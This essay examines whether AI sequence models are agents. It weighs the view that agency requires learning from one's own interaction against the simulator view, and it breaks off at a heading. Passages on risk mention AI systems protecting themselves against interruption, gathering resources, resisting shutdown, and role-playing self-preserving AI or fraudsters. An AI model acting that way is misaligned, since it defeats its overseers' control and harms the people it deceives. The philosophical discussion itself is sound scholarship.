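# Are AI sequence models agents? Learning from one's own interaction as a test of agency

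## What the question asks

A sequence model assigns probabilities to the next item in a series, given the items so far. The items may be words, patches of an image, moves in a game or commands to a robot arm. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are sequence models of text, and their makers begin by training them to predict recorded writing. Companies now also use these models to search the web, edit files, write and test programs, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The industry calls the resulting systems agents. The question is whether they are agents, or whether they only reproduce the recorded behaviour of people who were. The answer depends on what counts as an agent, and perhaps also on how the system came to behave as it does.

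### From prediction to action

Take the unfinished sentence "She put the kettle on the". A model of English might give "stove" a probability of 0.6, "hob" 0.2 and "table" 0.1, and spread the last 0.1 over every other word (the figures are invented). During training, a program looks up the word that really comes next in the recorded text and charges the model a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. The penalty is about 0.5 if the text goes on with "stove" and about 1.6 if it goes on with "hob". An algorithm then nudges the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that fix its output, so that the same penalty would come out slightly smaller next time. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its items, each given the ones before, so in logarithms the terms simply add up:

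log p(s₁, …, sₙ) = log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Lowering the penalty on each item therefore makes the whole recorded text more probable. A model trained only in this way is a base model.

A base model only assigns probabilities to the possible next items in a text, which are usually tokens (words or pieces of words). To generate text, a program draws one item at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. The model's weights don't change during this process, and the only new thing is that its output becomes part of its next input.

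The drawn items can also be actions. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind network of about 1.2 billion weights. Reed and colleagues turned records from 604 tasks, including Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm, into flat strings of tokens and mixed in ordinary text and captioned images. Most of the records came from specialist programs that had each learned one task by trial and error, and the team found it effective to keep only episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's score. Gato learned to predict the logged actions and the text, but not the images, which the training penalty left out.

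To start a task, Gato receives the opening of a successful demonstration, followed by the first observation from the game or robot. It samples an action token by token, decodes it and sends it to the game or robot, which returns a new observation. Gato appends this observation to the sequence and samples the next action. It reached more than half of the expert's score on over 450 of the 604 tasks, although in training it had never tried an action and seen what followed. On Atari, the specialist agents that produced its training data still outperformed it.

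In this loop the predictor has become a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of inputs and actions. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a policy the same way, except that it includes rewards in the history. It defines an agent as an autonomous decision-making entity that interacts with an environment. The environment is whatever receives a system's outputs and supplies its inputs.

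Turning a predictor into a policy changes what depends on its output, even though the change in code looks small. While the model is training on the kettle sentence, a bad guess is penalized but doesn't change the recorded text that follows. Inside the loop, a sampled action alters what arrives next. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) distinguishes predicting which text comes next from predicting what will happen after an action, and points out that standard training on text directly supervises only the former. The worry is older than today's tool-using systems. *Shaking the foundations*, a technical report on sequence models used for control, mentions a common perception that these models don't understand the cause and effect of their actions.

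A language model needs more software to turn its predictions into actions. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a function that trims or summarises the history to fit the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. The model then generates text, which may include reasoning and formatting, and a parser extracts the one command that goes to the environment. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) notes that the output may not correspond to any valid action, in which case there is nothing to extract. This surrounding software is called the scaffold. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) also counts the sampling settings, such as how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, as part of the policy. The policy therefore belongs to the whole system, and the same weights can yield a different policy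 with another prompt or parser. Someone who asks whether "the model" is an agent should say whether they mean the weights or the whole system.

### Where learning can happen

Such a system can learn in three places, and much of the dispute turns on which of them count.

One is training on recorded data, as with the kettle sentence or Gato's logs. The model's weights change in response to the behaviour of other people or programs, and its guesses have no effect on the data.

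Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions of its own and an algorithm makes them more or less likely according to a reward. The amount of feedback that comes from the world varies a great deal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a common arrangement for chatbots, in which the model writes a complete response and a reward model, a separate scoring system, scores it with a single number. In the formal description, the "environment" is the text itself. The state is the string of tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the string with that token added. The score is therefore the only new information the model gets from the environment. A program that learns a game by playing it, or a coding model that is rewarded when its program passes tests, gets a good deal more information back.

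Learning can also take place inside a single run, with the weights fixed. *Entropic Activation Steering* describes one set-up in which a language model chooses which of several arms to pull in each round, as if at a row of slot machines, and receives a line of text in response. That line is added to the prompt for the next round. If the model's choices improve as the record grows, the improvement is called in-context learning, because it comes from the text in the input and disappears when that text is removed. Whether in-context learning is evidence of agency is a separate dispute.

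The field's older usage tied the word "agent" closely to RL. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in its history of the term, describes RL agents as systems that learn their policies through repeated interaction and explicit trial and error. It then presents agents built on language models as a new paradigm, in which a pretrained model serves as a ready-made controller. The paper treats this change as mostly a gain, because what the model learned from the internet carries over to new tasks. The same change gives rise to the interaction criterion, the claim that a system is an agent only if it learns about its environment through its own interaction with it.

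### Four running cases

Four systems make the differences easier to keep apart.

If someone gives the opening paragraph of a story to a base model trained on a vast amount of fiction, the model will continue the story. It may write a character who schemes, perhaps quite competently, to get an inheritance, but the model's output changes only the text it processes next.

Suppose a neural network is trained to copy expert chess moves. It learns from positions paired with the moves that strong players chose, and plays no games during training. Gato is a documented system of a similar kind. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, instead learned chess by playing against itself. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) uses AlphaZero as an example of learning, agency and autonomy working together. In a given position, the copying network and AlphaZero might well play the same move.

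A frozen language model, one whose weights no longer change, runs tools in a scaffold. It reads an error message, edits a file, runs the program again and reads the new message. Its outputs have real effects, which it then receives as input.

The last case is a model that its makers trained further by RL, so that its own past attempts have shaped its weights.

| Case | What its outputs change | Did its own attempts shape its weights? | Can it learn while running? |
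|---|---|---|---|
| Base model continuing a story | The text it reads next | No | In context |
| Network copying chess moves | The board, and so the opponent's replies | No | No, if it sees only the current position |
| Frozen language model with tools | Files, programs, websites | Depends on its earlier training | In context, and through notes the scaffold saves |
| Model trained further by RL | Text or the outside world, depending on the task | Yes | In context, once frozen |

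Real products combine these cases. ChatGPT began as a base model, which OpenAI then trained on example conversations and by RL from human feedback. A company that runs such a model with tools is combining the third and fourth cases. The cases isolate individual features, so an argument about the chess copier may not apply to a coding assistant.

### Two senses of "agent"

In engineering, the word "agent" can apply to almost anything. The philosopher Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), quotes the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines AI as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". Each agent implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions. All four cases meet this definition, even the story-writer if its own growing text counts as an environment, and so does a motion-sensitive light switch.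 Wong complains that the textbook assumes without argument that artificial systems are agents. That seems fair, though such a broad definition makes the assumption easy to defend. Engineers often mean something narrower. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) separates the bare sense, in which anything that does anything is an agent, from the long-standing AI sense of a system that acts effectively and purposefully to achieve goals. It adds a sense from law and economics, in which an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another.

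Philosophers usually mean something more demanding by "agent", a being that is the source of its own actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception, on which an agent is a being with the capacity to act intentionally. Someone who turns on a light and alerts a burglar has acted, because turning on the light was intentional, even though alerting the burglar was not. The standard theory adds a causal account, on which an event is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. Opponents reply that an agent can start something for no reason, and that agency lies in this power to initiate. Both camps agree that agents initiate their actions, but they disagree about what it is to initiate one.

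Wong illustrates the contrast with a hand. A person may raise it to greet someone, or it may rise because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain. In the chess case, the question is whether the move is something the network does or something the experts' habits cause through the network. The standard theory gives the sceptic limited support here, because it concerns the present causes of an action, and a belief can still cause a person's actions if it came from a book. Whether the network has anything like beliefs and aims is a harder question, but if it did, their second-hand origin would not obviously matter.

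Wong also separates two easily confused questions: whether a particular behaviour is an action, and whether the system is an agent at all. Philosophers have mostly worked on the first, because nobody needs to ask the second about healthy adults. With machines, we have to ask whether the system is an agent before asking whether its behaviour is an action. We can tell a learned process's output from a faulty circuit's without showing that the learned process is active in any substantial sense.

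Speakers used both vocabularies at a May 2026 symposium held by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. According to *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre granted that AI agents interact and adapt but held that their goals come from outside, whereas agency in the philosophical sense includes pursuing one's own ends. Anandi Hattiangadi went further and denied that current language models are agents in any meaningful sense, since they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Jeff Sebo suggested giving up the question of whether AI systems are "really" agents and instead distinguishing three levels: minimal agency, which is goal-directed, adaptive behaviour; intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires; and rational agency, which adds reflection on them. These levels are useful, but the present question remains even at the lowest one,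 where it is disputed whether a model's goal-directed behaviour is its own or a copy of someone else's.

### What hangs on the answer

The question matters partly because the answer affects how to predict a system's behaviour. If a system's outputs continue the patterns in its records, the way to forecast them is to ask what the people in those records would have done. If the system pursues a goal, the way to forecast them is to ask what would achieve that goal. The two forecasts can differ in unfamiliar situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe agency and mental states where doing so successfully predicts behaviour.

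The question is also about risk. Chai and Railton describe a language model on its own as a statistical model that can act only in response to prompts. They see a distinctive danger in systems that form sub-goals nobody specified, such as protecting themselves against interruption or gathering resources.

The question also bears on responsibility. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents, quotes one paper's observation that questions of moral and legal responsibility in AI presuppose systems capable of blameworthy action. *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds the same presupposition in official guidance. A government framework in New South Wales, for instance, describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". The paper objects that a language model only generates the most probable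 next token, so regulators try to regulate a deliberating agent that does not exist and miss the engineering decisions they could audit. This account of language models is reasonable for a base model, but it leaves out how RL changes the probabilities. Chai and Railton doubt that accountability requires a unified mind. The law already fines corporations and breaks them up, even though a corporation has no psyche of its own.

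## The case for requiring learning from one's own interaction

Under the interaction criterion, a system must learn from its own interaction to be an agent, though such learning may not be enough. The criterion's defenders therefore only have to show that nothing without such learning is an agent. "Learning" here means that past events change how the system responds later, usually for the better. "Its own interaction" means that the system's outputs affected the inputs it learned from, so learning from a record of someone else's games does not count.

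### Three readings

The word "learns" doesn't specify when the learning happens. On the has-learned reading, the system's own past interaction must have shaped its current behaviour. The is-learning reading requires the system to be learning now. The can-learn reading requires only the ability to learn, even if the system has not yet used it. Here is how each reading applies to the four running cases.

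| Case | Has learned | Is learning | Can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model continuing a story | No | No, because only its own words come back to it | Only in context, and only if its text reaches something that answers |
| Network copying chess moves | No | No | No |
| Frozen language model with tools | Only if its earlier training included RL | Only if in-context learning or saved notes count | Only if in-context learning or saved notes count |
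| Model trained further by RL | Yes | During training; once frozen, only in context or through notes | During training; once frozen, only in context or through notes |

In the can-learn column, a system "can" learn only if it already has the means to do so. Without that restriction, the can-learn reading would exclude very little, because an engineer could attach an RL algorithm to the chess network or even rebuild a light switch into something that learns.

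The "yes" for the RL-trained model is less certain if its feedback came from a reward model. In that case, it did learn from its own outputs, but mostly about which outputs the reward model scores highly. That may not amount to learning about the environment where it will later work.

### Räz's argument from control

*The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz 2016) gives the plainest argument for the criterion. An agent needs control over what it does. It has that control only if the mechanism behind its behaviour is its own, so that the behaviour is up to the agent and not to someone else. A system comes to own such a mechanism by acquiring it through learning. Agency therefore requires learning.

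Räz presupposes the first premise but asks little of agents, who need no consciousness, no intentions and no reasons they could state. His argument depends mainly on the premise about learning, which he supports by asking who else might be in control. If a machine's behaviour comes from its designers' choices, it is up to them, and if it comes from a random number generator, it is up to nobody. The machine becomes a candidate for being in control only when its behaviour comes from its own interaction with the world. Räz applies the same thought to people. A newborn is not yet an agent, and becomes one by acting on the world and noticing how it responds.

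To watch control pass from designer to machine, Räz uses Projective Simulation, a small RL model that Hans Briegel and Gemma De las Cuevas introduced in 2012. It is a network of nodes. An input activates one node, and the program then moves at random along the connections until it reaches a node that stands for an output. Each connection has a weight h, and the probability of going from input s to output a is that connection's share of all the weight leaving s:

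p(a | s) = h(s, a) / Σ h(s, a′), with the sum taken over every output a′

In the invasion game, the model defends a row of doors. An attacker shows it an arrow and then moves one door to the left or right, and the defender blocks the attack by moving the same way. The model can tell the two arrows apart, but nothing in it connects an arrow with a direction. Every weight starts at 1, so at first it goes either way with probability one half. In the simplest version, each successful block adds 1 to the weight of the connection just used. One success with the right-pointing arrow raises the probability of moving right from 1/2 to 2/3, and nine successes raise it to 10/11, or about 91%. The full rule lets the model forget as well:

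h ← h − γ(h − 1) + λ

Here λ is the reward, which goes only to the connection just used and is zero after a failed block. The number γ, between 0 and 1, pulls every weight back towards its starting value.

Räz holds that the model's first moves are not actions, because they result from chance and from the structure and starting weights the designers chose. The model acquires its later probabilities through training, not from the designers or chance, and Räz is willing to call the resulting outputs very rudimentary actions. He rejects as candidates for agency two machines that never learn: one has the correct responses built in and blocks every attack, and the other always moves at random and blocks half. Since he rejects even the machine that blocks every attack, success is not his test.

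Success rates do distinguish the machines after 250 rounds, when the arrows switch meaning. One version of the learner drops from over 90% success to under 10%, much worse than guessing, and then gradually recovers. Versions that forget faster recover sooner but never block as reliably. The machine with built-in responses falls from 100% success to zero and stays there.

Räz describes a cleverer built-in machine that poses a problem. It repeats a move that earned a reward and switches to the other move after a failure. It handles the reversal at least as well as the learner, and its output depends on its history. Räz still doesn't count it as a learner, because its designers foresaw every situation and fixed the response to each. He thinks a real learner's mechanism must itself be able to change through interaction.

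Projective Simulation and the switching machine seem too similar for one to pass that test and the other to fail. Projective Simulation's designers also fixed its update rule, and under that rule the same history of arrows, moves and rewards always produces the same probabilities. From outside, both machines are fixed functions of their histories. The switching machine remembers what last worked for each arrow and Projective Simulation keeps a running total, which looks like a difference of degree. Räz concedes that the learning rule belongs to the designers, but replies that they can hand over more to the model, as in a later version that adds its own nodes for categories such as colour and direction. That is reasonable, but it makes ownership a matter of degree, so the switching machine ought to own a little of its mechanism too. The same problem applies to frozen language models, which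 are also fixed functions from histories to probabilities, although nobody wrote their responses case by case.

Räz himself holds the has-learned reading, as another of his examples shows. In it, every arrow arrives in a colour the model has never seen. The basic version of the model treats each arrow as a new input, so it can never use what it has learned. Räz calls it only a "potential agent", even though its learning rule is intact. A version that can group arrows by direction does learn, and counts as an agent. Räz accepts that the same program may therefore be an agent in one environment and not in another. He adds that a program that deliberates so slowly that its environment changes before it can learn would not be an agent in that environment either.

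### States that get their job through learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske came to a learning requirement by asking what reasons can explain if physical events already explain our movements. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the problem with the arm he raised to turn on his computer. Events in his nerves and muscles presumably explain why the arm went up, and if they do, it is unclear what his wish to write a paper is left to explain. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske separates the event that triggers a movement from whatever shaped the circuit so that this event triggers that movement. On his account, reasons help explain why the circuit was shaped that way, and learning gives them this role.

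*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) sets out the resulting conditions and gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one while exploring, the pellet tastes good, and a connection forms between that visual state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present, so the state acquires the role of guiding the bird's pecking because of what it indicates. According to Dretske, this is enough to say that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it and acts on that thought.

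A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks something in the world and causes an output. So does the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, which Dretske discusses in "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999). But an engineer or natural selection gave these states their function, and the individual thermostat or plant learned nothing. Daniel Dennett objected that Dretske had not explained why the function has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. One possible reply is that thermostats and plants would count as agents without this requirement. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and rightly so, since it restates the verdict that the theory was supposed to justify.

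Butlin looks for further support in the textbook by Russell and Norvig, who say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. Learning is valuable on this view because a designer's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong. But autonomy comes in degrees, and a system with none is still an agent under the textbook's own broad definition, so anyone who wants to make learning a requirement for agency has to add that claim.

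Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders do add it, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They require an agent to be interactive, autonomous (able to change state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state). They also hold that whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which one describes it. Someone who watches a program improve over a tournament sees its rules change, while someone who reads its code sees one fixed rule. This view would settle the puzzle about Räz's switching machine, but it would also make agency partly a matter of description.

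Without a requirement of this kind, the word "agent" covers too much. Floridi and Sanders start from the idea that an agent is anything that affects its environment, and they accept that at this level a man does not differ from an earthquake. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that the words "cause" and "force" already cover this meaning. She calls something an agent only if some things are up to it. Her test case is the self-driving laboratory, where an AI system proposes hypotheses and runs experiments on robotic equipment. It works without human help, but within limits that people set and often by methods they chose, so one could equally call it high-level automation. Van Lier leaves the case undecided.

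### Learning from consequences

Butlin also argues that Dretske's conditions for agency are too weak. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with correct labels. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected the pattern to the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, yet it pursues no goal. If one accepts that it is not an agent, then what matters is the kind of learning a system has undergone.

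The labels told AlexNet the right answer each time, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. In RL, a reward doesn't name the right action, and each action helps determine the next situation. An action that earns nothing now can therefore be worth taking because of where it leads. Butlin shows how a system learns this with Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the program moves that estimate in the direction of an error:

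R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Here γ, which earlier stood for forgetting, stands for a discount on later rewards.

Suppose a robot must walk down a corridor, which gives no reward, and then open a door, which gives a reward of 10. All estimates start at zero, the discount is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. On the first trip, walking produces no error, so its estimate stays at zero, while opening the door produces an error of 10, which raises its estimate to 5. On the second trip, walking produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises its estimate to 2.25. The robot now has a reason, in a thin sense, to walk down the corridor, even though that step has never been rewarded.

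Butlin thinks this sensitivity to what outputs lead to makes a system an agent. The system must respond selectively to its inputs because of a process that includes learning, and that process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs to obtain more of some feedback over a whole episode. He denies that programs for choosing among slot machines are generally agents, since pulling an arm doesn't change the situation they face next. The same reasoning seems to exclude Räz's defender in the invasion game, whose moves affect its reward but not the next arrow. Räz's other main example, a version of the model that learns to find its way through a maze, would pass because each step determines where the next one starts and the reward comes only at the goal.

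Butlin is equally firm that a network trained on the choices of a chess-playing RL system until the two behave alike is not an agent, although the original is. The copy's moves serve a purpose because the original made them for one. But the copy's training took no account of consequences, and the value of a move affected that training only through the data. He excludes base models for the same reason. When a base model writes a long text, each word affects its later inputs, but nothing in its training could have taught it to choose a word for that effect.

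Butlin allows that a base model might form part of an agent. A chatbot would have the necessary components if it could predict how a user would respond to each possible reply, evaluate the resulting conversations and choose accordingly. In a later article, *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, he argues that RL systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead have a form of agency that one may reasonably call acting for reasons.

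In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) make a version of the case that focuses less on training. They want to capture what makes behaviour an individual's own rather than typical of its kind. Anyone who knows cats can roughly predict what a cat will do, but a particular cat might push mugs off tables because of what has happened to it. In their model, three things always influence an agent's actions and goals: its environment, the expandable set of actions it can take, and its accessible history, which is what it has learned and achieved over time. The agent's actions then change all three. An agent can also form new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may try the stone on other things.

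Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply the model to two systems built on frozen language models. Coscientist plans and runs chemistry experiments with a web search tool, a document reader, a code runner and laboratory hardware. Its working memory resets after each experiment, so it has no accessible history, and they regard it as closer to a tool. The other system is a simulated town whose characters save what happens to them in a written record, retrieve relevant entries and periodically summarise them. If a character hears about a Valentine's party, it may change its plans for the day and remember the party afterwards. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that these characters fit the model within the simulation, and that there is a case for calling them genuine agents there. They doubt that the design would work as well in the open world, since the characters sometimes retrieve the wrong memory or invent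 events.

This verdict conflicts with Butlin's. The language model behind the characters is frozen, so each character's individual learning consists entirely of saved text. For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, such a record can supply the history an agent needs. Butlin looks at the process that gave the system its dispositions. Saved text would satisfy him only if the system uses it in a way that amounts to learning which outputs lead to which results. Defenders of a learning requirement can therefore disagree about the frozen language model with tools, the case closest to current commercial systems.

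### The argument from experience

RL researchers make a related argument, though their main concern is building intelligent systems. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argue that learning from human data is approaching its limits. They expect future systems to learn mostly from long streams of their own actions and observations, with rewards based on effects in the world. For example, someone who eats a cake can give a better signal about the recipe than a rater who only reads it. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, as an example of this shift. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

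AlphaProof is evidence that interaction can take a system beyond its human examples, but not that a system must interact to be an agent. Silver and Sutton's argument doesn't depend on the second claim.

Sutton came closer to that claim in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and learns from it. He regards having a goal as essential to intelligence, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because success at it changes nothing in the world. He also said that a language model can't be surprised in the sense that matters, since it doesn't adjust itself when the world responds unexpectedly. That last point is the is-learning reading, which depends on not counting adjustments within the context window.

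Patel suggested that pretraining, the initial training on recorded text, might provide a starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that prior knowledge must be about something that can turn out true or false, and that a system with no goal has no standard for the right thing to do.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied a few days later that animals don't start from nothing either. A zebra foal can run within an hour or so of birth. If it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained RL program does, it would not survive, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Karpathy suggested that pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution because it gives the system a workable starting point on which learning from experience can build. He compared language models to ghosts rather than animals, describing them as a different kind of intelligence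 distilled from human documents.

The analogy between the foal and a language model is weaker on the kind of feedback than on whose experience supplied it. Zebras that ran well survived to breed, so evolution's feedback came from consequences, which makes it more like RL than prediction. But that selection happened before the foal took a step, and its ancestors' successes are no more its own interaction than internet text is a language model's. Sutton may be right about which kind of feedback produces better minds, but the foal is still a problem for the claim that an agent's skill has to come from its own experience.

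### Instinct and birth

Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. The beetle still seems to be acting with a purpose, although it apparently never learned any of this behavior.

The defender might question whether such cases exist in pure form. *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* recounts that the psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked Lorenz's theory of instinct in 1953 but agreed that inexperienced animals can show stereotyped behaviour typical of their species. Lehrman disputed what this behaviour meant. The argument ran for decades, and Dhein, in *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, credits the distinction between instinct and learning with reshaping the study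 of animal behaviour. Doubts about the distinction make the boundary of the criterion vaguer, but they don't explain why an animal that had learned nothing would fail to be an agent.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that a single-celled organism lacks the autonomy of an agent because, although it keeps itself going, its response to light seems to depend entirely on its kind and not on anything it has been through. That is easier to accept for a microbe than for a beetle or a foal. A defender who wanted to include more organisms could treat evolution as learning by the species. Butlin's initial statement of his view leaves room for this, since he says that goals come from a history of learning or selection of a particular kind, but his definition mentions only learning and he leaves the biological cases for later work. Counting natural selection in general would make the scarlet gilia an agent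 again. It would also drop the requirement that the learning come from the system's own interaction, which separated the criterion from the view that any suitable history will do.

The can-learn reading handles this case best, because real animals with strong instincts can often learn something, so it counts them as agents from the start. That doesn't make their instinctive behaviour an action, since an animal might learn where to find food and still plug its nest by a fixed routine. An animal that can't learn anything fails the test on every reading.

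The readings differ more sharply over newborns. Räz says that his reader was not an agent at birth and became one gradually, which is less odd if agency comes in degrees. This also avoids a circle that might otherwise threaten the has-learned reading. If action requires earlier learning, and the first trials already had to be actions, no one could begin to learn by trial. Räz instead treats the first trials as outputs that later learning turns into the beginnings of action. Still, a baby that turns towards a voice seems closer to agency than a network that emits random moves. On the is-learning and can-learn readings, the baby is already an agent, even if it doesn't yet control much of what it does.

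### Duplicates and frozen systems

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces an exact physical duplicate of a living adult, which philosophers call Swampman. It would walk, talk and cook dinner just as the original would, but it has no past and has learned nothing. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the intuition that Swampman has mental states with content. It lists Dretske's theory among those this intuition threatens, because they make content depend on history.

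Butlin accepts that, on his view, Swampman is not immediately an agent, and he thinks this is the correct verdict. Swampman could learn from the moment it appeared, so on the can-learn reading it is an agent at once, and on the is-learning reading it becomes one as soon as it notices anything new. Anyone who finds Butlin's verdict absurd therefore has a good reason to prefer the can-learn reading. Defenders of the verdict have to explain why two beings that would do the same things, with the same internal causes, differ so deeply.

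Engineers routinely copy software, and they can run the weights of an RL-trained model on a second machine. Butlin says that his claims concern particular running systems, not algorithms, so one can ask whether the second system has learned anything. The natural answer is that it inherits the first system's history, since the first system's learning explains its weights, whereas no one's learning explains the swamp creature. But the first system's learning also helps explain the chess copier, through the recorded moves. A defender of the requirement therefore has to distinguish copying weights from copying behaviour. Butlin's theory suggests that the difference lies in how the weights were made. A process sensitive to consequences made the original weights, and duplication leaves them unchanged, while imitation makes new weights by comparing each output with a given answer. This distinction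 seems fair, but it means that the criterion no longer strictly requires a system to have done its own interacting.

The final case is an agent that loses the ability to learn. Brain injuries seldom remove that ability completely. Henry Molaison, the best-known patient with profound amnesia, got better at mirror drawing even though he could not remember practising it. But a system trained by RL does lose the ability completely if engineers fix its weights and deploy it with no memory of earlier inputs. Butlin holds that such a system is still an agent, because its outputs are actions if the right sort of process produced them, and the end of learning doesn't change what produced them. The frozen system is therefore still an agent on the has-learned reading, but on the can-learn and is-learning readings it stops being one when its weights are fixed, even if it goes on behaving exactly as before.

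The is-learning reading has a problem with ordinary people too. A pianist who plays a piece she mastered years ago may learn nothing from tonight's performance, but nobody would say she stops being an agent while she plays. A defender could combine the two remaining readings and count as an agent anything that has learned from its own interaction or can do so. This would admit newborns, Swampman and frozen RL systems, and would still exclude the chess copier. But Räz's argument does not support the combination. He held that a system owns its mechanism because the system acquired it, and neither Swampman nor a child in its first moments has acquired anything yet. Anyone who admits them only because they can learn needs a different reason for caring about learning, perhaps that an agent must be able to correct itself in response to feedback. That reason concerns what a system would do if circumstances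 changed, so the origin of the ability no longer matters.

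## The case that sequence models are imitators or simulators

Another sceptical view, unlike the learning requirement, is based on what a sequence model outputs rather than how it came by its behaviour. On this view, the output is the continuation of a text. If the text so far is a police interview, the model supplies the suspect's next line, and any aim behind the line belongs to the suspect. The best-known statement of this view is *Simulators* (2022), an essay written under the name Janus by a member of the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus uses "simulator" for a model trained to predict, and "simulacra" for the characters and processes the model produces.

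### A law and the things that obey it

Janus compares the model to a law of physics. The same laws govern a falling rock and a student taking an exam, but a wrong answer on the exam is evidence about the student's knowledge, not about the laws. A sequence model is likewise a rule that, applied repeatedly, continues whatever the text describes, whether that is a scheming heir, two people arguing or a table of rainfall. Janus therefore considers the question "Is GPT an agent?" ambiguous, because the simulator isn't an agent but some of the things it simulates, which Janus calls simulacra, may be.

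The case against the simulator being an agent rests on how it was trained. The training text includes the words of a prosecutor, then those of a defence lawyer, then just the year in a timestamp, and no single goal fits all of these. Training a model to predict better doesn't favour any of the goals in the text. It doesn't favour competence either, since a better model of a weak chess player predicts the weak moves more accurately. Janus's prediction orthogonality thesis is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to a limit set by the model's own power.

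One could reply that the model does have a goal, which is to predict well. The essayist Gwern Branwen has said that people who use GPT for long enough come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus answers that such an agent would steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, try to improve itself, and resist being switched off. Nothing in the training of a base model encourages this behaviour, because the training program never samples the model's outputs, so no output can make a later prompt easier or harder. Butlin concluded that base models are not agents for much the same reason. Janus says the argument applies only if training has produced a system that does what the training rewards. It would not cover a network that had picked up some other goal and predicted well as a means to it.

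### Role play without a player

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots. To make a simple chatbot from a base model, a developer writes a short preamble describing a helpful assistant, adds some sample dialogue, and lets the model continue the text with what such an assistant would plausibly say. Shanahan and colleagues call this role play, but they warn that the system is more like an improviser whose character takes shape during the scene than a trained actor playing a part chosen in advance.

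Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, then asks it yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it. The chatbot only makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones, and many objects may fit them all. If the user gives up, the chatbot names one of these objects. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which shows that it had not chosen an object beforehand. They think the same holds for the character the chatbot plays. At any moment, the system has a range of possible characters consistent with the conversation, and each new line narrows that range.

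In a footnote, they point out that a chatbot could easily commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Models that write out reasoning before they answer can do this, so the lack of commitment depends on the set-up and isn't a general property of sequence models.

Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot acts but doesn't act for itself, and that the simulator underneath has no agency at all. They see no true voice behind the characters for a clever prompt to bring out. But they think role play can still do harm. Fiction is full of AI systems that turn on people to save themselves, so a model may play that part if a prompt suggests it. A user who sends money to a role-played fraudster still loses it. Once the role play reaches the world through email or a bank account, they write, the distinction between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a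 little moot". Their claims cover only base models, and they think further training may blur the line between simulator and simulacrum.

### Is a simulacrum with a goal an agent?

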